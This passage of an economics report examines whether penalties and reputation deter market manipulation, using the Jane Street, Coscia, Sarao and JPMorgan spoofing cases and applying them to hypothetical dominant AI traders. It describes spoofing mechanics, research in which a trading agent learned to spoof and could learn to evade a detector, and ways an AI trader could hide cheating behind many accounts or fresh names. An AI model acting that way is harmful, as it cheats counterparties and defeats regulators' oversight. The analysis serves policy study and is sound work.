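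If Sebi is right, Jane Street risked a very large business for a comparatively small gain. Leaving out the alleged gains, it earned about ₹32,000 crore in India between January 2023 and March 2025, or roughly ₹14,200 crore a year. With a δ of 0.95, losing that income for good would cost it about ₹270,000 crore in today's money, 56 times the alleged gains. A 2% chance of permanent exclusion should have been enough to deter it. The firm may have believed its trades were lawful, as it still maintains, or expected any ban to be short, as it turned out to be. More of its Indian profits may also have come from similar trading, since Sebi has yet to investigate the other days.

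A manipulator only has to be large compared with the market it pushes. In September 2026 Sebi issued an interim order against two small related firms, Prrsaar Sampada and Chaubara Eats. The New Indian Express' *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026) reports that they allegedly used futures trades to distort the prices of smaller, less heavily traded stocks and profit on options. Aseem Juneja's blog post *SEBI Catches India's "Jane Street"* (2026) puts the alleged gains at about ₹28 crore over 23 trading days. That is a little over ₹1 crore a day, compared with about ₹230 crore a day in the Jane Street case. The firms' small size limited how much they could make.

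### Getting out with a profit

The manipulators who profited did not have to find willing buyers. Citigroup sold to dealers who had to keep quoting prices. Jane Street's options, if the allegations are true, paid out automatically at prices the firm had helped to set that afternoon. Vanderbilt never needed to sell. The Hunts, by contrast, had to find buyers for a huge amount of silver whose price they had driven up, and their lenders would not give them time to do so.

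The length of exposure also made a large difference. Citigroup was exposed for about an hour and Jane Street, on the days in question, for less than a day. The Hunts held their position for months, which gave the exchange time to change its rules. An AI system that trades quickly in many linked markets would have more opportunities for short trades like the first two. It could also be harder to catch, because a supervisor who looked at each market separately might see only losses in stocks and gains in options.

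A larger position makes manipulation more profitable when the profit comes from contracts that settle automatically in cash, but only until the trader's orders start to move the price of those contracts. If the trader instead has to sell the asset whose price it has pushed up, a larger position is harder to exit.

All of these markets survived. The large stake that Olson thought would restrain a dominant trader does so only if investors leave a market that mistreats them. How quickly they respond seems to depend on who they are.

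EuroMTS's dealers were professionals who could see at once what had happened. Some stopped quoting prices for a time. *Citi trades prompt MTS limits* reports that within days the platform's operator had limited each dealer's orders. In any two minutes, a dealer could send no more than €1 billion of orders or 20% of average daily volume, whichever was greater. At the €1 billion limit, Citigroup's 18-second sale would have taken more than 20 minutes, long enough for the dealers to lower their prices.

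India's small options traders knew much less about what was happening. A Sebi study found that 93% of more than 10 million individual traders in futures and options lost money over the three years to March 2024. Sebi suggests that manipulation may explain some of those losses, but most of these traders would probably have lost money anyway. They had no practical way to tell which losses manipulation had caused. Enough of them kept trading that Jane Street could, by Sebi's account, manipulate the same index on 18 days in just over ten months.

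## Whether cheating is noticed: the spoofing prosecutions

Professional traders on an anonymous exchange do little better than India's small options traders at telling which of their losses came from manipulation. Because q depends on identifying the culprit as well as noticing the cheating, it can be tiny even when victims are alert. If victims notice half of spoofed trades but can name the culprit in only one of every 100 they notice, q is at most 0.5%. The threat of losing $10 million a year would then deter the bond-trading system from cheating only when the gain is $950,000 or less.

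The American spoofing cases are useful here because investigators reconstructed the trading order by order, and some of the victims testified.

### An order book without names

An order book is an exchange's running list of offers to buy and sell, sorted by price. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's (CFTC's) *Complaint for Injunctive Relief, Civil Monetary Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2015) describes the book for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). Traders can see the total quantity on offer at each of the ten best prices on either side. The exchange adds together all the orders at the same price, so traders usually cannot pick out a single order or tell who placed it. The exchange's computer matches each order to buy with whichever seller offers the lowest price, so a buyer cannot refuse to deal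 with a particular cheat even if it has guessed who the cheat is.

Anonymity also protects honest traders. Other traders could easily exploit a fund with a million bonds to sell if its name appeared beside a large sell order, so an exchange that published names to expose spoofers would help those traders too.

The broker Themis Trading pointed out that every order on CME's system carries a code, known as Tag 50, that identifies the trader. An exchange can therefore readily trace spoofing to a trader if it looks, while counterparties have almost no way to do so.

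### Michael Coscia

Coscia, an American futures trader, used a program that placed a small order he wanted to fill and several large ones he didn't. The *Final Notice* (2013) from the FCA, the British regulator, describes one cycle in oil futures on ICE Futures Europe in London. Buyers were offering $115.86 a barrel and sellers were asking $115.88. The program placed an order to buy 17 contracts at $115.86. In the next quarter of a second it added three sell orders for a total of 261 contracts, each at a lower price than the one before. Other traders took these as a sign of heavy selling, and some sold to Coscia at $115.86. The program cancelled its sell orders at once, then used the same trick in reverse to sell the 17 contracts at $115.88.

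The cycle took less than a second and made $340. The people on the other side each lost a cent or two a barrel and saw only that the price had moved.

Coscia ran the program in 18 contracts on CME's exchanges for ten weeks from August 2011, and also in London for the last six. It placed more than 450,000 large orders, according to the appeal judgment in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (Ripple, 2017). On CME, traders filled 36% of his small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. He made about $1.4 million there and another $280,000 in London.

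His victims included some of the world's most sophisticated trading firms. At his trial, a witness from Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds. Teza Technologies lost $10,000 in an hour, and XTX Markets probably lost a few hundred thousand dollars. A $480 loss is hardly worth investigating, even if a firm suspects cheating.

According to the FCA, one large participant stopped trading on ICE because of the damage Coscia's orders were doing to its algorithms. It left before any regulator had punished him, and he continued spoofing. Its departure also took business away from the exchange and from every honest trader there.

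He stopped when ICE, having identified the pattern with a monitoring tool, told him of its concerns, before any formal penalties. In July 2013 the FCA fined him about $900,000, and the CFTC (2013) announced that he and his firm would surrender $1.4 million in profits, pay another $1.4 million and stay out of American futures markets for a year. CME added an $800,000 fine and a six-month ban. In 2016 a judge sentenced him to three years in prison in the first federal prosecution for spoofing.

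ICE found the pattern within weeks, which is encouraging for anyone who relies on exchanges to catch cheating. But Coscia's orders were very easy to spot, because his large ones typically made up three quarters of everything on offer near the best price.

### Navinder Sarao

Sarao traded the E-mini from his home in west London, and his scheme lasted much longer. In the US Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2016), he admitted to running it from at least January 2009 to April 2014.

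His main program placed about five large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved, so they stayed visible but were unlikely to trade. He switched it on more than 3,600 times. Another program added one contract to his order whenever someone joined the queue at the same price. This sent his order to the back of the queue, where it could stay at the best price with little risk of trading.

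On 4 May 2010 Sarao was the fifth-largest trader in the E-mini contract. He bought and sold 65,015 contracts, made $876,823 and ended the day with no open position. Two days later, during the "flash crash", the E-mini fell by nearly 5% in about four minutes and then recovered. Sarao's program had been running for more than two hours and accounted for between a fifth and just under a third of sell orders in the visible order book. He switched it off about a minute before the steepest fall. Economists still disagree about how much he contributed to the crash.

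CME had noticed some of Sarao's behaviour long before. According to an FBI affidavit quoted in Business Insider's *The trader allegedly connected to the 2010 'Flash Crash' supposedly bragged about*, the exchange contacted him in March 2009 about orders he had entered and cancelled before the market opened. It wrote to him again on the day of the crash and copied his broker. Sarao told the broker that he had called CME and said "kiss my ass".

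The broker's behavior is important evidence about reputation, because it was one of the few firms that dealt with Sarao repeatedly and knew his name. By the CFTC's dates, he kept trading through the broker until October 2011, 17 months after the letter. He then used three more brokers. The letter was about a different kind of order from the ones he was later convicted for, so the broker may not have understood what he was doing. It was also earning commission from one of the biggest traders in the market.

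The authorities acted only after an outsider brought them evidence. The law firm Hagens Berman credits a whistleblower it represented with prompting both the civil and the criminal case. American law offers whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what the CFTC collects in a large case. This reward helps with the problem of the $480 loss, because a share of a big penalty can pay for work that no single victim would find worthwhile.

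British police arrested Sarao in April 2015, six years after CME's first enquiry. He was still trading that month, although regulators had sent him a questionnaire the year before and he had answered it falsely. He admitted to $12.9 million in unlawful gains, out of total trading profits that the CFTC put at about $40 million. The settlement announced by the CFTC (2016) required him to pay more than $38 million and permanently banned him from trading.

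He had spent four months in jail after his arrest. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that in January 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention instead of more jail time because he had helped the government catch others. BloombergQuint's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* adds that he showed investigators how to recognise spoofing in an order book, which they used to reprogram their detection software.

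### JPMorgan

Coscia and Sarao had few customers to lose. JPMorgan had thousands, which makes it a better test of whether reputation restrains a large trader.

In September 2020 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million over spoofing in precious-metals and US Treasury markets. The spoofing lasted from 2008 to 2016 and involved 15 traders and hundreds of thousands of orders. The total consisted of $172 million in surrendered profits, $312 million for victims and a $436 million penalty. The Justice Department charged the bank with wire fraud but agreed to drop the charges if it kept to the terms of their agreement for three years.

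In 2008 the regulator, the CFTC, began to investigate complaints that somebody was manipulating the silver market. It closed the investigation in 2013, after about 7,000 hours of staff time, without finding grounds for a case. JPMorgan's traders were spoofing silver futures throughout those years. The complaints were mostly about large bets on a falling price, so the investigators may have missed the spoofing because they were looking for a different kind of manipulation.

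Insiders helped the later investigation. John Edmonds, a former trader on the metals desk, pleaded guilty in 2018 and said he had learned to spoof from senior colleagues. He and another former trader, Christian Trunz, testified against their superiors. In 2023 a judge sentenced Gregg Smith, the desk's top gold trader, to two years in prison and Michael Nowak, the head of the desk, to a year and a day.

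Clients had little reason to leave. The victims were mostly anonymous traders on the futures exchange, and prosecutors argued that some of the spoofing got better prices for the bank's hedge fund clients. A bank can cheat strangers to benefit its clients, whose continued business then rewards the cheating.

JPMorgan's trading business shows no obvious damage. Its revenue from trading bonds, currencies and commodities was about $14 billion in 2019, $21 billion in 2020 and $17 billion in 2021. The pandemic lifted trading at every large bank, so those figures could hide a small loss of clients. But in late 2022, a few months after a jury convicted Nowak and Smith, the largest gold-backed fund hired JPMorgan as a second custodian for its bullion. The hire is a strong sign of trust from the industry in which the bank's traders had cheated.

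### How often regulators would have to catch a spoofer

The sums in these cases show roughly what q regulators need for penalties alone to deter spoofing. The last column divides the gain by the total payments, so it ignores prison, bans and lost business.

| | Length of conduct | Gain | Total payments | Chance of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coscia | 10 weeks | $1.7 million | $4.5 million | 37% |
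| Sarao | 5 years or more | $12.9 million | $38 million | 34% |
| JPMorgan | 8 years | $172 million | $920 million | 19% |

These are much lower than the 71% that Citigroup's fine implied. But JPMorgan's figure is too low, because the bank paid long after it profited. It rises to 28% with a δ of 0.95 a year and eight years between the middle of the conduct and the settlement.

Nobody knows whether the true chance is above or below these levels, because the record includes only spoofers who were caught. Spoofing would be a very bad business if every spoofer ended up like Sarao, but if nine others did the same and escaped, the chance of punishment would be 10% and the average spoofer would make a substantial profit.

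The number of prosecutions reflects the authorities' effort more than the amount of spoofing. The Justice Department charged four people with spoofing futures between 2011 and 2017, then 16 in the following two years, according to the law firm Milbank's *Spoofing under US and UK law*. The people who are prosecuted are also likely to be unusually persistent or careless. A trader who spoofed once a week, with orders of ordinary size, might never show up in the data.

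Selection bias may also make reputation look weaker than it is. When customers spot a cheat and leave early, the cheating ends and nobody prosecutes, so the court record consists of cases in which private punishment failed. This bias could matter for a dealer whose clients know its name, but not on an anonymous order book.

### Punishing on weak evidence

The firm that left ICE could not single out the guilty party, so its response affected everyone. In *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984), Edward Green and Robert Porter studied when such a response makes sense. They modelled companies that agree to limit their output but see only the market price, not what the others produce. A low price may mean that someone cheated or only that demand was weak. The companies can still keep their agreement by starting a price war of fixed length whenever the price falls below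 a certain level.

In equilibrium no company cheats, and all of them know this, so every price war punishes companies that did nothing wrong. They still have to respond to low prices with price wars, because cheating would otherwise be profitable. Simulated AI traders have learned similar rules.

Suppose investors in the bond market see only their own trading costs. Costs are unusually high in 5% of months if every dealer is honest, and in 25% if the bond-trading system manipulates prices. The system earns $1 million a month from honest trade, and a dollar next month is worth 99 cents to it today. After any month of unusually high costs, investors leave for a year.

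This threat deters the system from manipulation worth up to about $1.4 million. If investors could see the manipulation itself, the same boycott would deter manipulation worth up to about $11 million. Noise weakens the threat in two ways. Cheating raises the chance of a boycott by only 20 percentage points, which is the relevant q, because the system faces a 5% chance even if it is honest. The system also has less future business to protect, because false alarms will interrupt trade anyway.

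This modest protection does a great deal of harm to the innocent. On average, investors trade for 20 months and then stay away for 12, so they are absent three eighths of the time even though nobody has done anything wrong. Small investors would also be tempted to return early unless they expected bad treatment during the boycott.

### Why a good record wears out

Noise also makes it easier for a trusted trader to cheat. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (2004) that customers eventually discover that such a trader cheats, but this can take a very long time.

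In Mailath's earlier example, good conduct leads to a good outcome 90% of the time, and bad conduct does so 40% of the time. A system that cheats in one trade out of ten therefore produces bad outcomes 15% of the time instead of 10%. Suppose a fund trading with this system starts out 99% sure that it is always honest, and suspects that otherwise it cheats at exactly this rate. The fund needs about 375 trades, on average, before it thinks honesty and cheating are equally likely, which takes 31 years at one trade a month.

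If 375 funds pooled their results, they would have as much evidence after one month as one fund would have after 375 months. A dominant AI trader deals with so many parties that its cheating leaves a lot of statistical evidence, but using it requires collecting the results and knowing which ones belong to the same trader. On an exchange, only the exchange or its regulator can do this. Both need to keep linking the record to the same trader, which is harder if an owner can retire one system and start another.

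### Intent when nobody wrote the strategy

A suspicious pattern of orders does not by itself prove spoofing. Coscia's lawyers pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, and American law separates spoofing from ordinary cancellation by intent. As Ripple explained, prosecutors must prove that the trader meant to cancel the order when placing it. An order that the trader plans to cancel only if the market changes is legal.

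Much of the proof against Coscia came from his program, which cancelled the large orders after a fraction of a second, when anyone partly filled one, or when the small order had traded. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act like a decoy and pump the market. Sarao's emails provided similar evidence, including a request for a function that would cancel an order if the market got close to it.

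Suppose the owner of an AI system tells it only to make money, and it discovers by trial and error that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them is profitable. No programmer could testify to being asked for decoy orders, because nobody asked for them. In *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022), David Byrd trained a simple profit-seeking agent in a simulated stock market, and it learned to spoof on its own.

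Statistics played a large part in Coscia's trial. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed open for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. A learned strategy would leave the same kind of damning evidence, but that evidence would show what the system did, and a criminal court needs to know what a person intended. Alessio Azzutti, Wolf-Georg Ringe and Siegfried Stiehl argued in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation and Collusion on Capital Markets* (2021) that self-learning systems expose this weakness in laws designed for human traders.

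Regulators do not always have to prove intent. Clifford Chance's *Spoofing the first criminal conviction comes in the US* (2015) notes that a trader in the UK can be liable in civil law without proof of intent. In the United States, a separate CFTC rule against manipulative schemes covers recklessness as well as intent. An owner who kept running a system after an exchange had complained about its orders would have a weak defense under that rule.

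A strict intent requirement also gives owners a reason not to look closely at how their systems make money. Liability for the conduct itself removes that reason, but it risks punishing some honest traders whose cancelled orders look like spoofing. Green and Porter's model has the same trade-off between deterring cheating and punishing firms that did not cheat.

AI systems may be easier to investigate than people in one way. If the owner has kept the version that placed the orders, investigators could run it in a simulated market and measure how often it spoofs when given the chance, which they could not do with a human trader like Gregg Smith. But the case against JPMorgan's traders relied on information from colleagues, and a desk run by software has few people who could provide it.

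### Surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Regulators now have better tools than they did when Coscia and Sarao began spoofing. The law firm Rahman Ravelli's *Spoofing Market Manipulation 2020 Year in Review* (2020) described British and American authorities searching large volumes of trading data for spoofing. In December 2024, CFTC staff advised exchanges that existing rules still apply when they use AI, and listed market surveillance among the likely uses.

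In April 2025, India's market regulator, Sebi, barred the stockbroker Patel Wealth Advisors over alleged spoofing in 173 securities. It estimated the unlawful gains at about ₹3 crore, so surveillance can detect fairly small operators.

In the United States, some changes have gone the other way. The CFTC is supposed to have five commissioners but had only one in the last months of 2025. In February 2025, to protect privacy, the Securities and Exchange Commission stopped requiring brokers to report individual customers' names and addresses to the database that records American stock and options orders. Investigators can still ask the broker, but this adds a step to identifying who placed an order.

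Better detection may also change how AI systems cheat. Byrd trained a detector to recognise spoofing and reduced his agent's rewards whenever the detector raised an alarm. The agent stopped spoofing and still made money, though less than before. An honest owner could use the same method to keep a system within the law, but a dishonest or careless one could end up with a system that has learned which kinds of manipulation the detector misses. The risk is greatest if the trader knows the detector well, and a dominant trader would have the most opportunities to learn about it because its orders generate many of the alarms.

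## Whether a bad record stays attached to an AI trader

A trader known to have cheated can escape the consequences by coming back under another name. The inequality leaves this out because it assumes that customers who stop trusting a cheat will recognise it the next time they meet. A bank that wanted to start afresh would need a new licence, new staff and new clients, but the owner of an AI system can copy the software to a new account, and the copy will trade as well as the original.

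### What free names cost honest newcomers

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studied this problem in the early years of online trading. In its model, players from a large group meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the victim gets −1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. After each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but nobody knows who is behind the name.

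If players can't change their names, others can refuse to cooperate with anyone who cheated in the previous round, which makes cheating unprofitable. But if a new name costs nothing, a cheat can gain the extra payoff of 1 and return under one in the next round, and everyone will trust it as a newcomer.

Players can deter cheats from changing their names by treating newcomers badly. In what Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues", newcomers cooperate and established players often cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, established players have to cheat the newcomers they meet in about 58% of rounds. A cheat that changes its name then loses, on average, as much as it gained by cheating. The dues reduce each player's lifetime earnings by about 5% compared with what it would earn if everyone always cooperated.

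In theory the group could do without dues for newcomers by threatening to stop all cooperation forever if anyone cheats, but then a single mistake, or one player who enjoys causing trouble, would ruin the game for everyone. Friedman and Resnick proved that no arrangement does much better than dues in a large group where mistakes sometimes happen. The dues fall on honest newcomers too because nobody can tell them apart from returning cheats.

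An entry fee for each new name could replace the dues, but it works badly when some players are much richer than others. In one of the paper's examples, rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee that stopped the rich from cheating and re-entering would have to be about 111, while a poor player can expect to earn at most 10 in its whole time in the game. In the same way, a fee large enough to deter a dominant trader would keep small traders out.

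Friedman and Resnick preferred to give each person one permanent name per market. Encryption can hide from the issuer which name belongs to whom. But the issuer must still know that two applicants are different people, and two copies of a program are not different people in any useful sense. An AI trader's permanent name would therefore have to belong to its owner.

### A reputation worth stealing with

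*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an AI agent that can abandon its name. The agent's reputation has two parts, each between 0 and 1. F is how well customers rate the agent, and M is how long and solid its record is. F moves towards the latest feedback, and M grows as the agent does more business. Together they determine how much business customers entrust to it. In the paper's numerical examples, the agent's share of the business it could have is the square root of F × M, so an agent with a perfect rating but a record of only 0.04 attracts a fifth of that business.

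In each period, the agent chooses whether to serve its customers honestly or steal some of what they have entrusted to it. If it is honest, it earns a fee and decides how much effort to put into the work. That effort affects its future rating. If it steals, it starts the next period in a worse position.

Like higher trading volume, a better reputation increases both what the agent has to lose (L) and what it can take (G).

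Starting again under a new name can be better or worse for an agent than keeping a damaged one. If each period's feedback makes up a tenth of the rating, a theft lowers a perfect rating only from 1 to 0.9. An agent with a full record would then keep about 95% of its business, whereas in the paper's examples an agent with a new name starts with 1% of the maximum. Gatta and colleagues found that agents generally have less reason to steal when a theft forces them to start again, so a market that responds to theft with one bad review may be too lenient.

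### How large a deposit would have to be

Customers could also demand a deposit that the agent forfeits if it steals. Its size depends on these quantities:

- v: the value of the business that customers entrust to the agent in a period.
- θ: the share of v that it can steal.
- f: its fee for honest work, as a share of v.
- s: the deposit, as a share of v.
- a: the cost per period of tying up each dollar of deposit.
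- k: the fixed cost of starting again after a theft.

Stealing earns the agent (θ − s)v − k in the current period, and honest work earns it (f − as)v before the cost of its effort. The two are equal when

**s = (θ − f − k/v) / (1 − a)**

Gatta and colleagues set v to the most business the agent could ever attract, because that is when it has the most to steal.

Suppose this maximum is $1 million. In the paper's main example, the agent can steal 70% of it, charges a 6% fee and would pay $50,000 to start again. If tying up a deposit costs 5% per period, the threshold is 0.59/0.95, or about 62%. With a $621,000 deposit, an agent that steals $700,000 is left with about $29,000 after it forfeits the deposit and pays to start again. An honest agent collects a $60,000 fee and spends $31,000 to tie up the deposit, which also leaves it with about $29,000.

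The fixed cost k protects customers of small agents but hardly affects large agents. With these numbers, an agent that never handles more than about $78,000 needs no deposit, while one that handles $100 million needs a deposit of 67%.

### What changes when the agent looks ahead

The threshold is based on profits in a single period, so it leaves out the fees that an agent would later lose by stealing. Gatta and colleagues also solved the problem for an agent that plans ahead, and found an exact answer for the limiting case in which reputations barely change from one period to the next.

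In this case, with no deposit, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting if θ is greater than f/(1−δ), and less tempting if it is smaller. This follows from the inequality in the first section, where the agent gains (θ − f)v by stealing once and loses fv in every later period, so v cancels out. With a fee of 6% and 70% available to steal, a better reputation makes stealing more tempting when δ is below about 0.91.

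If δ is 0.95, the agent in the example never steals, even without a deposit. If δ is 0.9, it steals only when it handles more than about $446,000 a period. Below that level, the cost of starting again is large compared with what it could take. A growing agent with years of good conduct may therefore have been honest only because it was still too small for theft to be profitable. A deposit of about 11% would keep this agent honest at any size, much less than the 62% required in the one-period calculation.

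These results may overstate the strength of reputation, because when reputations are nearly fixed, an agent that starts again stays at the bottom almost forever. Suppose instead that the agent gets no business for a while and then wins all of it back. At a δ of 0.95 and with no deposit, stealing would be unprofitable only if the agent went without business for at least 15 periods. An owner could shorten the wait by running several agents under different names and building up a good record for each. When one of them stole, the owner could move that agent's business to another.

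### What deposits cost honest agents

In the one-period example, the deposit costs an honest agent more than half its fee. Gatta and colleagues proved that, among agents that are always honest, those with larger deposits put no more effort into quality, and may put in less, because each extra customer brings them less profit. They suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets that have few other uses.

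A large deposit can even make stealing more tempting for an agent with a lot of business, if tying up the money is expensive enough. In the slow-changing case, this never turns an honest agent into a thief if the fee is larger than the cost of the deposit. Gatta and colleagues left open what happens when the fee isn't larger.

They also assume that a thief always loses its deposit. If it loses the deposit only half the time, and has to start again only when that happens, the one-period threshold in the example rises from 62% to about 137% of the business it handles. Tying up that much money would cost an honest agent more than its entire fee. Deposits therefore work much better against cheating that a victim can prove, such as failure to deliver, than against spoofing.

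Someone also has to decide whether an agent has cheated. Friedman and Resnick noted that a forfeitable bond needs a central authority, and that people on the internet often distrust such authorities. A contributor to the online discussion of *ERC-8004*, a proposed standard for AI agents, argued that a deposit gives too little security for most uses without a way to verify claims and settle disputes.

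### One large account or many small ones

A dominant trader that uses a single account would find it hard to escape a bad record by opening a new one, because its size would identify it. If the bond-trading system closed its account after a scandal and a newcomer took over a third of the market the next month, everyone would realize that the newcomer was the same system. The system could avoid suspicion by starting small and growing slowly, but it would lose most of its income in the meantime.

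This protection disappears if the system spreads its business over many accounts. Suppose it has 500 accounts that look unrelated, and each earns an equal share of its $10 million a year. If it cheats through one account and loses that account for good, it gives up $20,000 a year, so L falls to a five-hundredth of its former value, or $380,000 today when δ is 0.95. G is unchanged, because marking the close can still earn the system $5 million by raising the value of the bonds in all 500 accounts.

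A dealer whose clients choose it for its record would lose business by disguising itself this way, since 500 short records attract less business than one long one. A trader on an anonymous exchange would not, because nobody there chooses whom to trade with.

A bad record can also attach to the wrong party when thousands of small investors use the same AI model. If the model manipulated prices through some of their accounts, those investors would get the bad record, while the developer could keep supplying the model to others.

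### Identity rules in regulated markets

American stock market rules are meant to link separate accounts to the person in charge of them. Under Rule 13h-1, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million worth in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million worth in a month, must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) as a large trader. The trader must give its brokers an identification number and tell them which accounts the number covers.

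The rule combines all the accounts a person controls, including those held through other companies, and prohibits splitting accounts to avoid registration. Purchases and sales both count in full, so an electronic market maker cannot stay below the limit by ending each day with no position. *Petition for Rulemaking to Modernize the Identifying Activity Level Thresholds* (Khan, 2026) asks the SEC to update the limits because they now cover traders who are no longer meaningfully large.

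Brokers must keep records on customers who should have registered but haven't, but each broker need only consider the trades that pass through it. A trader that spread $100 million a day over 20 brokers would be legally required to register, yet it could stay below the limit at each one. The rule covers only listed stocks and options, so it would not apply to the bond-trading system.

The rule defines a large trader by who makes the investment decisions and who controls the accounts, so it would cover one owner with 500 accounts but probably not 500 investors who each chose to use the same model.

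Since 2018, European Union rules have required investment firms to give each trading algorithm its own code and to report which algorithm was responsible for a trade. New software gets a new code, but the firm keeps its identifier, so a regulator can still connect the old record to the firm.

Regulators can see these identities, but counterparties usually can't. The rules therefore raise q for official penalties but do little to help a customer avoid a trader that has cheated before.

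The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026) removed more customer details from the database of American stock and options orders in January 2026. Brokers no longer have to report companies' names or tax numbers either, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Approves Tamer Stock Audit Trail for Privacy* (2026). The database can still give each customer a code, as PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* explains. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, said in August that the agency would restructure the database and rescind the 2012 rule that created it, according to Roland's *US SEC's Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (2026).

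### Open registries for AI agents

Some developers want AI agents to deal with strangers without a regulator or exchange to vouch for them. In *ERC-8004*, De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed public registries for this purpose on Ethereum, a blockchain anyone can use. One registry gives each agent an identity, another records customers' ratings, and a third is meant to hold independent checks of its work. The first two went live in January 2026.

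Anyone can register as many agents as they like without proving who they are. Each agent's identity is also a token that its owner can sell, so a cheat could buy a good record.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on Ethereum and two other blockchains up to 13 May 2026. To find fake reviewers, they traced where each reviewer's account got its first money and flagged accounts that shared a source.

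| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers flagged as possibly coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Typical cost of posting one rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

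Unrelated people can get their first money from the same source, so some of the flagged reviewers may be genuine. But at least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had dealt with the agent. The ratings registry's only safeguard is a ban on owners and operators rating their own agents, which an owner can get around by opening another account.

One perfect rating would lift the typical agent's average above 90 out of 100. Because the registry accepts almost any number as a rating, a single hostile rating can destroy a good record. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. A dominant trader could use this to ruin the records of smaller rivals for a few cents each.

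So far there is little to steal, since the typical agent on Base had received only $0.70 in payments, though even that was 259 times the cost of changing its rating. Xiong and colleagues recommend that the registries accept only ratings backed by a real transaction and limit the influence of each person or company instead of each account.

*AgentValve* (2026) proposes a way to limit losses without knowing who owns which agents. Honest agents decide how much to risk with the agents they trust, and a cheat that creates a thousand fake partners cannot raise the total credit that honest agents have extended to it and its partners. This should work well against an unknown newcomer, but it would be a weaker check on a dominant trader, because so many honest agents would already have extended it credit.

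## What cheating has cost large firms

When a regulator publicly names a company as a cheat, the fall in its share price shows roughly how much future business investors expect it to lose. A share price is an estimate of the present value of the company's future profits, so an unexpected fall measures δ/(1−δ) × L without anyone having to track individual customers. Economists have used this method on thousands of cases. Companies that cheated their own customers or investors seem to lose a good deal more than the fine, but there is little sign that companies lose business for cheating strangers.

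### Separating lost business from the fine

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and its shares normally move in line with the market. Over the three days around the announcement, the market rises by 1% and the company's shares fall by 1%. The unexplained fall is 2%, or $200 million. If the company has to pay $30 million in fines and compensation, the other $170 million is its reputational loss.

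The calculation is harder in the United States, where news of a case usually comes out over several years as investigators, prosecutors and shareholders' lawyers act in turn. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2015), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, instead used British cases from 2001 to January 2011. At the time, British regulators announced nothing until they had finished a case, then published the offence and the payment together, and shareholders almost never sued. Of 341 announcements, 83 concerned listed companies or their subsidiaries. Armour and his co-authors removed those where the news had leaked, the compensation was unknown or something else could have moved the share price, which left 40.

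| Average, as a share of the company's value | Unexplained change in share price | Fine | Compensation | Reputational loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 cases | −1.68% | 0.15% | 0.12% | 1.41% |
| Customers or investors harmed (26) | −2.62% | 0.13% | 0.18% | 2.31% |
| Third parties harmed (14) | +0.24% | 0.19% | 0 | None (a gain of 0.43%) |

Across all 40 cases, the reputational loss was about nine times the fine, or five times the fine and compensation combined. But all of it came from the 26 cases where the company had harmed people who dealt with it, for example by selling them unsuitable investments or by keeping bad news from shareholders. In the other 14, the companies had mostly failed to check for money laundering or to report their trades properly. They paid larger fines relative to their size, and their share prices did not fall.

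### Why it matters who the victim was

Klein and Leffler's theory predicts this pattern. Customers who learn that a firm cheated other customers expect the same treatment, so they leave or ask for better terms. If the firm cheated strangers, its customers have less to fear, and the strangers have no business with it to withdraw.

Armour and colleagues count one Deutsche Bank case as harm to a customer and a second as harm to third parties. In the first, in 2004, the regulator fined the bank's subsidiary Morgan Grenfell £190,000. A client had asked the firm to quote for a large package of shares, and the firm traded in seven of those shares before it won the job, so the client paid more. The bond-trading system had an incentive to do something very similar to the pension fund. In the second, in 2006, the regulator fined Deutsche Bank itself £6.4 million for trading shares in the truck maker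 Scania while it was arranging a sale of them. Its trading moved the price.

An AI trader could do both kinds of harm on the same day, by shading a quote to a pension fund and then spoofing an exchange. If the British pattern holds, only the shaded quote would lose it much business, so market discipline is likely to be weakest on anonymous exchanges. JPMorgan's trading business was healthy after its spoofing settlement, which fits this pattern.

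The evidence on third parties is thin, though. Only two of the 14 cases were market misconduct. The margin of error for the whole group runs from a loss of about 1.8% to a gain of about 2.7%, so a reputational loss several times the size of the fine is still possible. The sample also leaves out the best-known scandals, because news of them usually leaks. Citigroup's bond trades, which lost it a lot of government work, are not among the 40. When Armour and colleagues added back most of the cases they had removed, the average for third parties stayed close to zero.

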